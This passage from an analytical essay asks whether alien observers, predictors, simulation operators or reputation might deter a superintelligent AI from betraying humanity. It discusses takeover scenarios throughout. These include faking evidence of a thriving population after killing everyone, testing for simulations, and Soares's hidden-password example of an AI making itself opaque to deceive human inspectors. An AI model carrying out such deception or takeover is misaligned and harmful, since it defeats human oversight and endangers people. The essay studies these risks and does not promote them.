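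The same report describes two imagined universes in which the cube rule leads to opposite advice. In the first, about 7,000 grabby civilisations appear in each region the size of the observable universe, and 62 percent of them grow larger than one from Earth would. In the second, about 150 appear in a region of that size, and one from Earth would grow larger than roughly 80 percent of them. An AI from Earth would more often than not meet a stronger civilisation in the first universe, but would usually be the stronger party in the second.

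All of these models assume that some civilisations want to expand. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, doubts that old civilisations would have much reason to colonise whole galaxies, since extra resources eventually add almost nothing to well-being. Even if this is true of most civilisations, the outlook may not change much, because a few exceptions could fill the universe by themselves. An AI that aimed to make as many copies of something as possible would be one such exception.

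Doubt about whether aliens exist does not defeat the argument by itself. Even on Cook's less favourable approach, an AI would put the chance of grabby civilisations in its future at about 15 percent, which could be high enough to meet the condition that an observer exists. The timing and the question of what the aliens would know are more serious difficulties.

### What distant observers could see

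Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated the maximum distance at which a civilisation with humanity's present instruments could detect signs of humanity's present technology. For radio, they assumed a receiver like the Square Kilometre Array, a large group of dishes in South Africa.

| Sign of technology | Greatest distance for detection |
|---|---|
| Planetary radar, aimed at the observer | 12,000 light-years |
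| Deep Space Network transmissions to spacecraft | 65 light-years |
| Nitrogen dioxide pollution at its 1980 peak | 5.7 light-years |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 light-years |
| A Voyager probe's transmitter | 0.97 light-years |
| City lights | 0.036 light-years |

The nearest star to the Sun is a little over 4 light-years away, which is slightly too far for Earth's phone networks to be detected from there and much too far for its city lights. Signals that could be detected from farther away mostly have not travelled that far yet. Marconi sent the first radio message in 1895, so no one more than about 131 light-years away can have received a radio signal from Earth.

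An advanced civilisation could build much better receivers. The distance at which a radio signal is detectable grows with the square root of the receiver's area, so detecting the same radar from Andromeda would take about 43,000 times the area of the dishes that Sheikh and colleagues assumed, or about 1,400 square kilometres, slightly less than Greater London. Detecting the Deep Space Network from there would take a receiver about the size of Asia, and detecting phone networks would take one with 25 times the surface area of the Earth. These are minimum sizes because they ignore the blurring of signals by gas between the stars. A civilisation that controlled a galaxy could probably build even the largest of these receivers if it had a reason to look.

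A critic of the Andromeda warning objected that the distance and the energy required made it hopeless. A defender answered that the aim was to influence an AI on Earth, and compared the broadcast to shouting out of a window that an intruder is in the room, which can worry the intruder even if no police are outside. But a superintelligence could calculate how far the signal would carry and who was likely to receive it. A civilisation that had been expanding from Andromeda at half the speed of light for more than five million years would already have reached Earth. Any civilisation from there must therefore be very young, uninterested in expanding, or already here in secret.

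*Mitigating the damage* is more pessimistic about transmission and suggests that Earth's signals would be legible only within a few hundred light-years. Its alternatives include a huge mirror that makes the Sun appear to blink and bacteria with the message written in their DNA. It acknowledges that sending such a complicated message might require an aligned superintelligence, which humans would have to build first.

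Even with a perfect receiver, a distant civilisation might not be able to detect a betrayal. If the AI in the running case took over the factories and kept them running, pollution and radio leakage would continue. If it killed everyone, the cities might go dark and the air might clear, but cleaner technology could have a similar effect. Nitrogen dioxide has already fallen to between a third and a half of its peak without any catastrophe. Sheikh and colleagues note that an outsider could read the rapid changes in Earth's atmosphere as either reckless industrialisation or deliberate engineering.

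The AI can never overtake light that has already left Earth. Suppose aliens live a million light-years away and the AI expands at half the speed of light. They would receive the last signals from before the takeover a million years before the AI arrived. If the AI expanded at 99 percent of the speed of light, the lead would shrink to about 10,000 years. But those signals could not show that the takeover had happened, and the AI would control every transmitter afterwards. The aliens could at most learn from the early signals that another species had once lived on Earth, so they would know to ask what became of it.

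A hidden probe in the solar system would have a much better view. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without producing signs visible across galaxies, so an empty-looking sky is weak evidence that nobody is expanding. It favours searching for artefacts nearby, for example in detailed photographs of the Moon. Humans have not looked very hard, and a small, dark probe could easily have escaped notice. Sheikh and colleagues estimate that Arecibo's radar, the most powerful ever built, could have detected a reflective balloon 41 metres wide only within about 22 million kilometres, much less than the distance to Mars.

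An AI might search the solar system much more thoroughly before it moved against humans. Finding nothing would reduce its fear of being watched, though it could never rule out a well-hidden probe. Aliens who had watched secretly for millions of years might also continue to do nothing, so the AI would have to guess whether they would ever act on what they saw or tell anyone else.

Physical records could outlast the people who made them. Voyager 1 and 2 carry information about humanity and may remain intact for billions of years, but both left Earth in 1977 and carry no record of later events. They are also easy to catch, since Voyager 1 is only about a light-day from Earth and a craft travelling at half the speed of light would reach it in about two days. Layers of rock containing fallout from nuclear tests would be harder to remove, unless the AI dismantled the planet. The layers would show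 that a technological species had lived on Earth, but not how it had ended or whether the AI was responsible.

### Faking the evidence

Outsiders could see so little for themselves that they would depend heavily on what the AI showed them when they met it. It could show them real humans living well, or it could fake the evidence. The progenitor essay reports a worry, raised by a friend of its author, that an AI might alter people's brains to make them smile for the cameras. An AI could also kill everyone and invent records of a flourishing civilisation.

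Let *K* be the cost of keeping humans in good conditions and *F* the cost of a convincing fake. If aliens would detect the fake with probability *d*, and being caught would cost the AI *L*, it should keep real humans only if

*K* ≤ *F* + *dL*.

Suppose keeping humans takes 10 units of resources, a fake takes 1, and being caught means losing 100. The AI should keep the humans only if it expects at least a 9 percent chance of detection. A distant meeting makes the fake more attractive, because the AI has to start spending resources on real humans immediately but can wait to produce a fake until shortly before anyone sees it.

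A defecting AI would probably have time to prepare for meeting aliens. Light from a civilisation expanding at half or three-quarters of the speed of light travels well ahead of it, so the AI would usually see the aliens long before they met. It could store human DNA, let everyone die and grow a new population when it needed one. The people it showed to the aliens would then be real, healthy and perhaps happy, and might sincerely believe a false history of their species.

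If aliens expect AIs to fake evidence of having kept their makers alive, they may stop asking for it. Suppose half the AIs they meet have kept their makers alive and half have faked it. If the aliens' tests pass all genuine evidence and catch 90 percent of fakes, an AI that passes has a 91 percent chance of being honest. If the tests catch only 10 percent of fakes, that chance falls to 53 percent, barely above the 50 percent without any test. An AI that knew this would have no reason to keep humans alive as evidence.

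The author has no strong answer to this and calls verification one of the argument's weaker links. The author's best reply is that an AI that had spared its makers would want others to be able to confirm it, and might invite inspectors or build lasting records. This helps only if an honest AI can do something that a dishonest one would find difficult or resource-intensive. The difficulty of verification also weakens the essay's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because an advanced AI that could fake a trustworthy mind could probably fake a contented population too.

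Aliens might be able to test whether an AI had kept humanity alive by checking human broadcasts. An AI could let humans broadcast freely and continuously from the day it became dominant. Aliens at different distances would receive different parts of the broadcast and could compare them later, and the AI could not alter signals that had already left. An AI that let humanity die and revived it 500 million years later would leave an obvious gap. But a dishonest AI could start transmitting invented human conversation on the day it killed the last person, and running a transmitter would take far fewer resources than supporting a civilisation.

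Hidden probes would be harder to fool, because they could compare the AI's account with what they had observed. An AI that gave even a small probability to their existence might hesitate to lie, since it would not know which of its claims they could check. But this would deter it only from actions the probes could recognise. A probe in orbit might detect the disappearance of eight billion people, but it would have much more trouble telling whether living people still owned their factories or depended on an allowance from an AI that had seized the factories.

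## Observers who can only predict, and operators of simulations

Light from Earth will never reach some distant agents, so an AI could not deceive them with a faked broadcast or a staged population of happy humans. These agents can respond only to a prediction of the AI's conduct, based on what they know about how such minds arise and reason. The operators of a simulation, by contrast, see everything the AI does, including thefts of property that no telescope could detect.

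### A bargain with a model

Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* shows how prediction might replace observation. A dying species builds a superintelligence, 9-tsiak, to maximise a quantity called A. Within milliseconds of waking, 9-tsiak infers from the universe's age, 12.8 billion years, that it is almost certainly not the first of its kind. An older superintelligence would have an unbeatable lead and probably destroy it. In a sealed part of its mind, 9-tsiak builds a model of this rival and threatens to ruin a large region of space unless the two can reach a fair settlement.

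The model, Older Brother, replies that it is frightened too. When it woke, it could not tell whether it was the oldest, so it also negotiated with a model of something stronger. Before either party knows which is stronger, each does better by agreeing that the stronger will make room for the weaker. The stronger might leave the weaker a star system, or both might adopt a weighted average of their goals, which the story calls a "values handshake". The agreement works without any signal between them because each can model the other well enough to know it will reach the same conclusion.

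Older Brother also demands that other superintelligences agree to spare any species that might build a superintelligence, because it could never have existed if someone had wiped out its own makers. It promises to destroy any superintelligence that has not agreed. 9-tsiak accepts, and also agrees to hide its activities from these species, which in the story explains why humans see no aliens.

Readers of the story raised two good objections. The first was that an AI might not want to compromise. If it values every extra paperclip equally, it would rather have a 50.001 percent chance of filling the universe with paperclips than be certain of filling half of it. The second was that an AI considering the bargain already exists, and a rival that nobody ever built cannot punish it. Older Brother replies that it acts as if its choices could determine whether it ever comes into existence.

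Even if real superintelligences made this bargain, it would mainly protect species that have not yet built a superintelligence. The humans in the running case have already built one, so they would qualify for protection only because they might build a second.

### Three ways to respond to a prediction

Whether Older Brother's answer makes sense depends on how an agent should make decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, the agent chooses the act that would cause the best outcome. Under *evidential decision theory*, it chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. *Logical decision theory* is a family of theories in which the agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes one version.

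The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time shows someone an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would take only that box. A causal reasoner takes both boxes, because the choice cannot change what is already in the closed one. Evidential and logical reasoners take only the closed box. They receive $990,000 on average, while people who take both receive $11,000.

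Suppose a distant agent will promote the AI's goals in its own region, but only if it predicts that the AI will keep its agreement with humans. The payoffs are those of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and the prediction is right 90 percent of the time. If the AI cooperates, it gets 3 points nine times in ten and nothing otherwise, for an average of 2.7. If it defects, it gets 1 point nine times in ten and 5 points otherwise, for an average of 1.4.

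A causal reasoner rejects this calculation because nothing the AI does affects the distant agent's decision. If the AI thinks the distant agent has a 50% chance of cooperating, it expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting, and defecting has the higher expected score at any other probability too.

| How the AI reasons | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
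| Causally | 1.5 | 3 | Defect |
| Evidentially | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| Logically, if the distant agent models its reasoning | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperate |
| Logically, if the distant agent considers only its training | 1.5 | 3 | Defect |

With these payoffs, cooperation is better for an evidential reasoner if the prediction is right more than five times in seven. The same is true for a logical reasoner whose reasoning the distant agent has modelled. But suppose the distant agent bases its prediction only on how the AI's makers trained it, and that some training methods tend to produce cooperative AIs. If an evidential reasoner was unsure of its own training, it might cooperate, because cooperating would suggest that it had been trained in one of those ways. A logical reasoner would defect, because reaching a different conclusion would not change its training.

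A causal reasoner could commit to cooperating before anyone modelled it, because the commitment would then help cause the prediction. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, points out that this reasoning does not extend to agents elsewhere in the multiverse, because their models are not based on a later version of the AI. He also reports a survey in which about 30 percent of professional philosophers favoured taking both of Newcomb's boxes and about 20 percent favoured one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

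Nobody knows which decision theory an advanced AI would follow. If it reasoned causally, an agent that could only predict its behavior could not deter it, unless the AI suspected that it was itself the model the agent was running.

### Minds that reason alike

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that rational strangers could cooperate without communicating. In Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game, 20 people each send in a C or a D. A player who sends C gives each of the others $2, and one who sends D gains $5. Each player receives $38 if everyone sends C and $5 if everyone sends D, but whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by sending D.

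Hofstadter replied that rational players with the same information will reach the same answer, as schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will all get 39. A player who concludes that C is rational can therefore expect the others to conclude this too. He called this reasoning *superrationality*, and it does not require the players to be identical. Sending C is worthwhile if it raises the number of other cooperators a player should expect by more than 2.5 out of 19, or each other player's chance of cooperating by about 13 percentage points.

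Information about the other players can remove this reason to cooperate. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker, whose predictions have almost always been right, telling a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice then provides almost no further evidence about the others' choices, so defecting is better. If the postal worker tells everyone something similar, they all defect and end up poorer than if they had been told nothing.

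Players could avoid this by deciding in advance to ignore the postal worker. Some decision theorists think a rational agent should always follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned its circumstances, an approach they call *updateless*. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a coin and asks an agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, even though an agent who already knows the coin landed tails only loses $100 by paying.

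The AI in the running case already knows the result of its coin toss, because it knows that it is stronger than the humans. Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed* compares a similar coin toss to a poor person asking a rich one for charity, because before knowing who would be rich, each would have agreed to help the other. An updateless AI might honour such an agreement with humans if it thought they would have done the same for it. But if the humans were the stronger side, they would have to be able to predict how the AI would behave with the roles reversed, and the AI could reasonably doubt that they could.

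### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have found a way for two programs to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma if each can read the other's code before it moves. The simplest method is for a program to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, notes that such a program would defect even against one that differed only by an irrelevant comment in the code.

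*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced a more robust program called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots can cooperate even though each needs proof about the other, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) briefly explains why.

1. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
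2. FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof of *P*. The proof system can therefore establish that if *P* is provable, *P* is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any system that can establish this about *P* can also prove *P* itself.
4. FairBot finds the proof, so both programs cooperate.

The programs can be in different languages. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. In the original proof, FairBot can search without limit, but Critch extended the result to programs that can search only a limited number of proofs. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a variant that looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program does too.

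None of this requires affection or a future round, so it seems well suited to AIs that expect never to meet again. But the 2014 paper also describes PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally. Humans who hand an AI their factories without being able to tell what it will do are close to unconditional cooperators. On If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to customers who cannot tell working cars from broken ones. A dealer who realises this has no reason to sell them a working car, however much they would pay for one.

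Distant agents may be able to reason better than humans, but they do not have the AI's code. They would have to work out which minds are likely to exist and how those minds would treat the species that built them. *The Hour I First Believed* imagines superintelligences doing this by modelling the simplest possible universes in full. The FairBot result shows only that mutual prediction need not lead to an endless loop once each side has the other's code, so it gives no reason to think distant agents could do this.

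### Cooperation without a particular partner

Oesterheld applies superrationality to a universe so large, or a multiverse so varied, that many agents in it reason alike. He considers someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little of it remains. That person could reduce it slightly further, for a gain of 1 unit, or create a society full of art and science, worth 100 units to distant agents who value such things. Elsewhere, an art lover might face the opposite choice in a world with plenty of art and much easily relieved suffering. If the two reason alike, each can take their own generosity as evidence of the other's. Giving up 1 unit is worthwhile if it raises the chance of receiving 100 by more than one percentage point.

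This kind of cooperation involves no punishment. A selfish choice is just unwelcome evidence that similar agents are choosing selfishly too. The agents don't need to check on one another, and they can help agents who will never be able to help them in return. Oesterheld recommends that everyone who reasons this way pursue the same weighted sum of all their goals.

An AI that wanted paperclips might therefore leave human property alone because agents elsewhere would want it to, and expect some of them to make paperclips where they live. For this to work, the AI would have to care about paperclips in places it could never see, and its choice would have to correlate with the choices of agents who cared about creatures like humans. Oesterheld expects real correlations to be weaker than those in his thought experiments. If humans did not reason superrationally, the AI would have no reason to treat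 them as partners, because helping agents who don't reason this way is no evidence that its own partners will cooperate. Humans would then benefit only if enough of the AI's partners cared about them.

Critch thinks discussions of this subject overemphasise pairs of civilisations simulating each other. If civilisation A simulates B, it must also simulate B's simulation of A, and so on without end. A short argument like the one FairBot relies on avoids this regress and needs far less computation. Bargaining with one imagined partner at a time is also inefficient. Critch suggests asking instead what a very large number of civilisations would approve of, so that all of them at once have a reason to respond well.

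Critch expects the answers to look like ordinary morality. His main example is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. By the same norm, aliens should ask before visiting Earth. If distant civilisations share this norm, it supports the running argument better than a norm against extinction would, because taking someone's factories without consent crosses a boundary even if nobody dies. But Critch does not expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically. He also says that the norms would not solve AI safety, since humans still steal after thousands of years of strong norms against theft.

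### Refusals and threats

Soares thinks there is a crucial difference between a distant agent declining to do an AI a favour and promising to harm it. By a threat, he means a commitment to make another agent worse off, and oneself too, in order to change the other agent's behaviour. An agent that declines a bad trade is only looking after its own interests.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) argue that agents who follow their theory resist extortion, because yielding to threats attracts more of them. Suppose ten agents could each threaten to make the AI lose 50 points unless it hands over 20. If they predict that it will give in, all ten threaten it and it loses 200. If they predict that it will refuse, only agents stubborn enough to carry out a useless threat will threaten it. With one such agent, the AI loses 50. Refusing is the better policy if fewer than four of the ten are that stubborn.

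Soares accepts that an AI might give in to a threat if the threatener would carry it out even after seeing it fail, and if giving in would not encourage others to imitate the threatener. He thinks real conditions are different, because other agents would modify themselves to seem stubborn if that got them some of the AI's wealth. This is a prediction about which agents exist rather than a theorem. A causal reasoner might also yield to any threat it expected the other side to carry out.

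One way to classify a penalty is by whether the observer would still have a reason to impose it if nothing could influence the AI.

| Response to a defector | Reason to do it anyway | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A rival AI stops trading with it | The rival might lose its own property | Refusal |
| A distant agent does not promote its goals | The agent saves resources | Refusal |
| Surviving humans withhold a reward | They keep what they would have paid | Refusal |
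| Simulators stop a program they had been running for other purposes | They save computing power | Refusal |
| Older Brother destroys an AI that made no promise | None, unless it wants the territory | Threat |
| A friendly AI creates copies of a rogue in order to punish them | None | Threat |

One proposal is to warn misaligned AIs that aliens will fight them. By the same test, this warning is a threat unless the aliens would want to fight anyway.

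An AI has little reason to ignore a refusal, but a distant agent can refuse only what it would otherwise have given. If the AI expected nothing from distant agents, it loses nothing when they refuse it. They might also have many better uses for their resources than rewarding restraint on Earth. They could threaten a much larger loss, but an AI that follows logical decision theory would then have grounds to ignore them. Logical decision theory therefore makes an AI care about distant agents' predictions while reducing its fear of the most severe penalties.

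Some people who want to make AI safe worry about distant threats. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* recommends preventing an early AI from thinking about alien superintelligences at all, partly because an imagined one might blackmail it into adopting different goals and hiding the change from its programmers. A commenter on the page considers the danger too remote to worry about, since an AI able to think that deeply about aliens would already need sound judgement about its own weaknesses. If developers followed the recommendation and the AI never undid their work, the AI would also not respond to promises of distant reward for treating humans well.

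### Tests by simulation

Even a causal reasoner might fear the operators of a simulation, who can watch it take the factories and then respond. Bostrom's simulation argument gives the AI some reason to suspect that it is in one. If advanced civilisations run many simulations of worlds like this one, most minds with experiences like ours are simulated. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom calls the idea that this uncertainty could restrain an AI "anthropic capture".

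Rolf Nelson had already proposed creating such uncertainty deliberately, by promising that a future friendly AI would test copies of rogue ones. He explored the idea in blog posts including *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). In one example, Alice and Bob toss a coin to decide who builds an AI. Alice would build a friendly one, but Bob would accidentally build one that cares only about its reward. Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will also run a copy of Bob's, show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won, and cut off its reward unless it treats people decently.

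Nelson assumes that Bob's AI values a successful takeover at 1 if it ignores people and at 0.999 if it leaves them reasonable freedom. If *s* is the chance that the AI is Alice's copy, ignoring people is worth 1 − *s* on average. The AI should therefore leave people their freedom if *s* is more than 0.001, and a fair coin toss could make *s* far higher. The result depends on how little the AI gives up by leaving humans free. If leaving human property alone meant giving up half of everything it could gain, *s* would have to exceed one half.

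Nelson presents this as a last line of defence. He lists several ways it could fail, including that the AI might:

- destroy the world before considering whether it is in a simulation,
- have makers who programmed it to assume that it is not in one,
- create many simulated copies of itself, or
- have goals that refer only to things outside any simulation.

Nelson also discusses a similar 2004 case by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a villain called Dr Evil learns that he may be a duplicate who faces torture unless he surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil should surrender, though he was not entirely comfortable with this. Nelson says he would not accept the reasoning if someone tried it on him.

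Someone else noticed that a rogue AI might defeat Nelson's plan by modifying itself to ignore threats before it looked at the outside world. A friendly AI that simulated the rogue AI would see the change and know that the threat could not work.

Turchin wrote his message to future AIs partly to make them suspect they are being tested. He gives a 50 percent chance that an AI reading it is in a simulation, a 10 percent chance that such a simulation tests the AI's behaviour, and a 10 percent chance that such a test concerns violence towards its makers. Together these give a 0.5 percent chance that the AI is being tested for such violence. He compares this with the one-millionth of its resources that he thinks kindness would take, and concludes that kindness is worth about 5,000 times the resources it takes. All three probabilities are guesses. Even if they are right, a 0.5 percent chance of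 losing everything would justify an AI in giving up at most 0.5 percent of what it has.

Turchin also asks developers who test AIs in simulations to nest the simulations, with a random number of levels. An AI that broke out of one level could not be sure that it had reached reality, so escaping would remain risky. He thinks advanced AIs would have their own reasons to run similar tests. An AI designing its successor would want to know whether the successor would turn on its maker, and might test this by giving the successor weak makers.

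Donald Hobson objected that an AI which values only effects in the real world will act as if its world is real, because nothing it does in a simulation matters to it. Turchin replied that aliens might be watching the real AI, but they would not see everything it does, as the operators of a simulation could. A better answer is to reward the simulated AI with something outside the simulation.

### Payment from humans who survived

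David Matolcsi (2024) makes such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humans somewhere build an AI that shares their values and come to control a large part of the universe, Matolcsi wants them to simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. An AI that takes over one of these societies passes if it prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leaves people unharmed. It must then permanently change its own code so that it will let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. In return, the real humans give it ten real planets. An AI that fails may get at most a computer to run on.

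An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would lose one planet by showing restraint in the real world and gain ten by showing restraint in a simulation. Restraint is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being in one of these simulations is more than one in eleven. If 20 of every 100 civilisations like ours succeed, 80 lose to an AI, and each success simulates 100 takeovers, there would be 2,000 simulated takeovers for every 80 real ones. An AI that had just taken over would then have a 96 percent chance of being simulated. If only one civilisation in 1,000 succeeded, the chance would fall to about 9 percent, almost exactly the break-even point.

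That second case also shows why Soares says, in a reply to Matolcsi, that the number of simulations is irrelevant. The one successful civilisation would run 100 simulations and give ten planets for each, for a total of 1,000. The AIs in the 999 lost worlds would give up one planet each. Running 50 simulations and giving 20 planets for each would come to the same total and give the AI the same incentive. An AI that maximises expected paperclips would compare what the survivors give with what the losers' worlds are worth to it, and Soares doubts that the survivors could give more.

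Matolcsi agrees that running many simulations would be unnecessary for an ideal reasoner. He thinks the first AI to take over might instead reason causally, and might be more impressed by a high chance of being simulated than by a small chance of a huge reward. He also tries to keep the plan from being a threat, so the simulated AI should be glad it was created, even if it fails the test.

The offer protects more than survival, since humans would keep the Earth and live freely there. However, it does not require the AI to keep an agreement or obey human law, and an AI could pass the test after seizing power. Matolcsi would reduce the reward in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He concedes that this would not stop an AI in a hurry from using nuclear weapons if they improved its chances of success.

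The survivors might also change their minds. Commenters pointed out that people today cannot bind their successors, just as a child cannot commit to spending their future fortune on toys. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of that fortune on toys. Some people plausibly would, and the plan may need only a few of them. But the AI would have to judge whether anyone would still want to keep the promise a million years after the danger had passed.

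### Whether the AI could tell, and what the operators would want

Soares thinks a superintelligence would know when it had reached reality. The real world contains far more computing power than any simulation humans could build, so the AI could set itself problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring certain very large numbers. It could also make brilliant trades on the stock market and see whether prices reacted as they would if millions of real people were involved. The real world would also contain a convincing history of how the AI and the computers it runs on came to exist.

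These tests would expose a simulation built with present-day computers, but Matolcsi's simulators would control galaxies. They could interfere with the AI's senses or even its reasoning, and if necessary could raise a biological civilisation on a real planet under a sky of fake stars. His rules also require the AI to bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and it fails if it starts by testing its surroundings.

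Matolcsi's side of this exchange is more convincing for a newly powerful AI. No experiment inside a world can rule out that it is a simulation run by operators with far greater resources, perhaps living under different laws of physics. But the AI does not need certainty, because it could put off any permanent change to its code, keep humans alive for the time being, and grow more powerful until a simulation on that scale seemed absurdly wasteful. The AI in the running case is already a superintelligence with nothing to fear from humans, so it may be past the stage at which Matolcsi's offer would restrain it.

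Soares also replies that simulators might reward an AI for sparing humans, but might equally reward it for pursuing its own goals well, or for filling the universe with corkscrews. If half the operators rewarded restraint with ten planets and the other half rewarded ruthlessness with ten, their influence would cancel out. Soares suspects that people imagine kind simulators because they want things to turn out well.

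Matolcsi replies that anyone simulating this moment in Earth's history probably has some connection with it. The obvious candidates are humanity's descendants and the AIs that replaced humanity, and he thinks the descendants have at least as good a reason to run the simulation. An AI could also learn from his essay that some people intend to reward AIs for restraint, whereas it has no comparable evidence about simulators who value corkscrews. This is a fair reason to give the possibilities different weights, but it does not establish how much they should differ.

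The AIs that won could run simulations too. One commenter suggested that a victorious AI might create many worlds in which young AIs prosper by ignoring humans, so that its younger self would have had little reason to hold back. Matolcsi answered that the size of the reward is what matters, and that humans should be able to offer a larger one, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would not give up more than one planet to gain one.

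Simulated rewards may have more influence on an AI with modest goals. If it wants only to survive or to protect its own reward, it gains little from owning one more planet, and it could lose everything it cares about if the operators switched it off. Hobson's objection would not apply, since its reward would matter to it as much inside a simulation as outside. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that such AIs might respond to remote incentives from people who never gained access to the project that built them. Those people could use the same incentives to turn an AI against its developers.

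## What observers would infer from how an AI treated humans

A rival AI or an alien civilisation that learned an AI had betrayed humans would have to judge whether that AI would betray it too. Humans would have been much weaker than the AI, and the observer might not be. The penalty for defecting therefore depends on whether betraying the weak is a sign that an agent would also betray the strong.

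### Honest and selective dealers

If Anyone Builds It compares a superintelligence's promises to used cars. A working car might be worth $10,000 to a buyer and a broken one nothing. If a dealer who knows which cars work asks $8,000 for one he says works, the buyer should pay only if the chance that he is telling the truth is above 80 percent. Some dealers sell working cars to everyone. Others judge how much each customer knows, then sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would make promises the way the second kind of dealer sells cars.

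Suppose a mechanic hears that a dealer sold a broken car to a novice. She learns that the dealer isn't honest with everyone, but she would have inspected any car she bought from him anyway.

The same reasoning applies to AIs. Call an AI *honest* if it keeps its agreements with everyone, and *selective* if it keeps them only with partners who can check whether it will. Observers begin by thinking that an AI is equally likely to be either. A selective AI betrays humans, and news of this gets out 90 percent of the time. An honest AI never does, but 5 percent of the time observers hear a false accusation and believe it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an AI is honest after news of a betrayal:

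(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.05.

If no such news arrives, the chance rises to about 0.90. The news is therefore very good evidence about which sort of AI it is. How much it should worry a particular partner is another matter. Let *h* be the chance that the AI is honest, and *c* the chance that the partner is capable enough for a selective AI to deal fairly with it. The partner can then expect fair treatment with probability

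*h* + (1 − *h*)*c*.

| Chance that the partner can check (*c*) | Before any evidence | After news of a betrayal | With a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 53% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 90% |

A partner who is certain it can check loses no confidence in the AI. If partners need to be 80 percent confident, as the car buyer does, the betrayal ends trade only with those whose *c* is below about 0.79. The AI would lose weaker partners and keep the strongest, who probably have the most to offer.

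Partners who can catch a cheat might still have some reason for concern, since they would rather not have to. Suppose that 45 percent of AIs are honest, 45 percent are selective and 10 percent are reckless, meaning that they try to cheat even partners who are likely to catch them. A confirmed betrayal of humans rules out honesty, so the chance that the AI is reckless rises from 10 to 18 percent.

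A partner could also become less able to check another AI's intentions over time. The weaker AIs Assadi describes, which expect to become obsolete, might be able to detect a treacherous AI's intentions today but not in ten years, so its betrayal of humans should already worry them.

People usually infer general character from a single betrayal, and they are often right. *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness* describes experiments in which people's decisions in one cooperative game predicted their decisions in others, and in which people strongly preferred partners who had cooperated before. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that human honesty might be so general because an instinctive distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than a complicated rule of keeping promises only when one's reputation is at stake. Someone who robs a helpless stranger shows that their distaste for cheating is weak, which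 should worry their powerful acquaintances too. Observers could draw the same conclusion about an AI only if training had given it similarly crude habits. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would do this, and an AI able to redesign itself could replace a crude habit with a rule that served it better.

### The hidden password

Soares explains how an AI could be selective by design. In his example, an agent that follows logical decision theory plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. The agent defects because the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. He thinks humans who release an AI without being able to tell how it will behave are in the rock's position.

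In his example, humans examine an AI's mind before deciding whether to release it. They understand most of what they see and guess that there is a 50 percent chance that it will later give them half the universe. That seems better than they can expect from the next AI, so they release it. But many treacherous AIs would have looked the same to them and been released too, so this AI loses nothing by being treacherous. It has good reason to make itself understandable if that is the only way to win humans' trust, but an even better reason to fool them into thinking they understand it.

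An AI can leave a few parts of its mind too obscure for humans to follow, hide a password there, and cooperate only with those who can read it well enough to find the password. In Soares's example, the password is "potato". An alien superintelligence examines the AI, finds the word and gets its cooperation, while humans don't find it and lose everything. PrudentBot, the program that exploits unconditional cooperators, behaves in much the same way.

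Soares considers two reasons other agents might refuse to deal with an AI that contained such a rule. The first is that they might object on principle. He doubts that many would, and doubts that all their trade together would be worth as much as the AI gained by the betrayal. He thinks that agents who resemble the rock should protect themselves by changing, since they cannot count on strangers to avenge them. The second is that some agents might be just capable enough to understand a simpler mind, but not one with hidden parts. An AI that makes itself harder to understand can therefore exploit more victims, but it also frightens away more partners. Soares does not know where the balance lies, though he would be surprised if alien superintelligences were put off.

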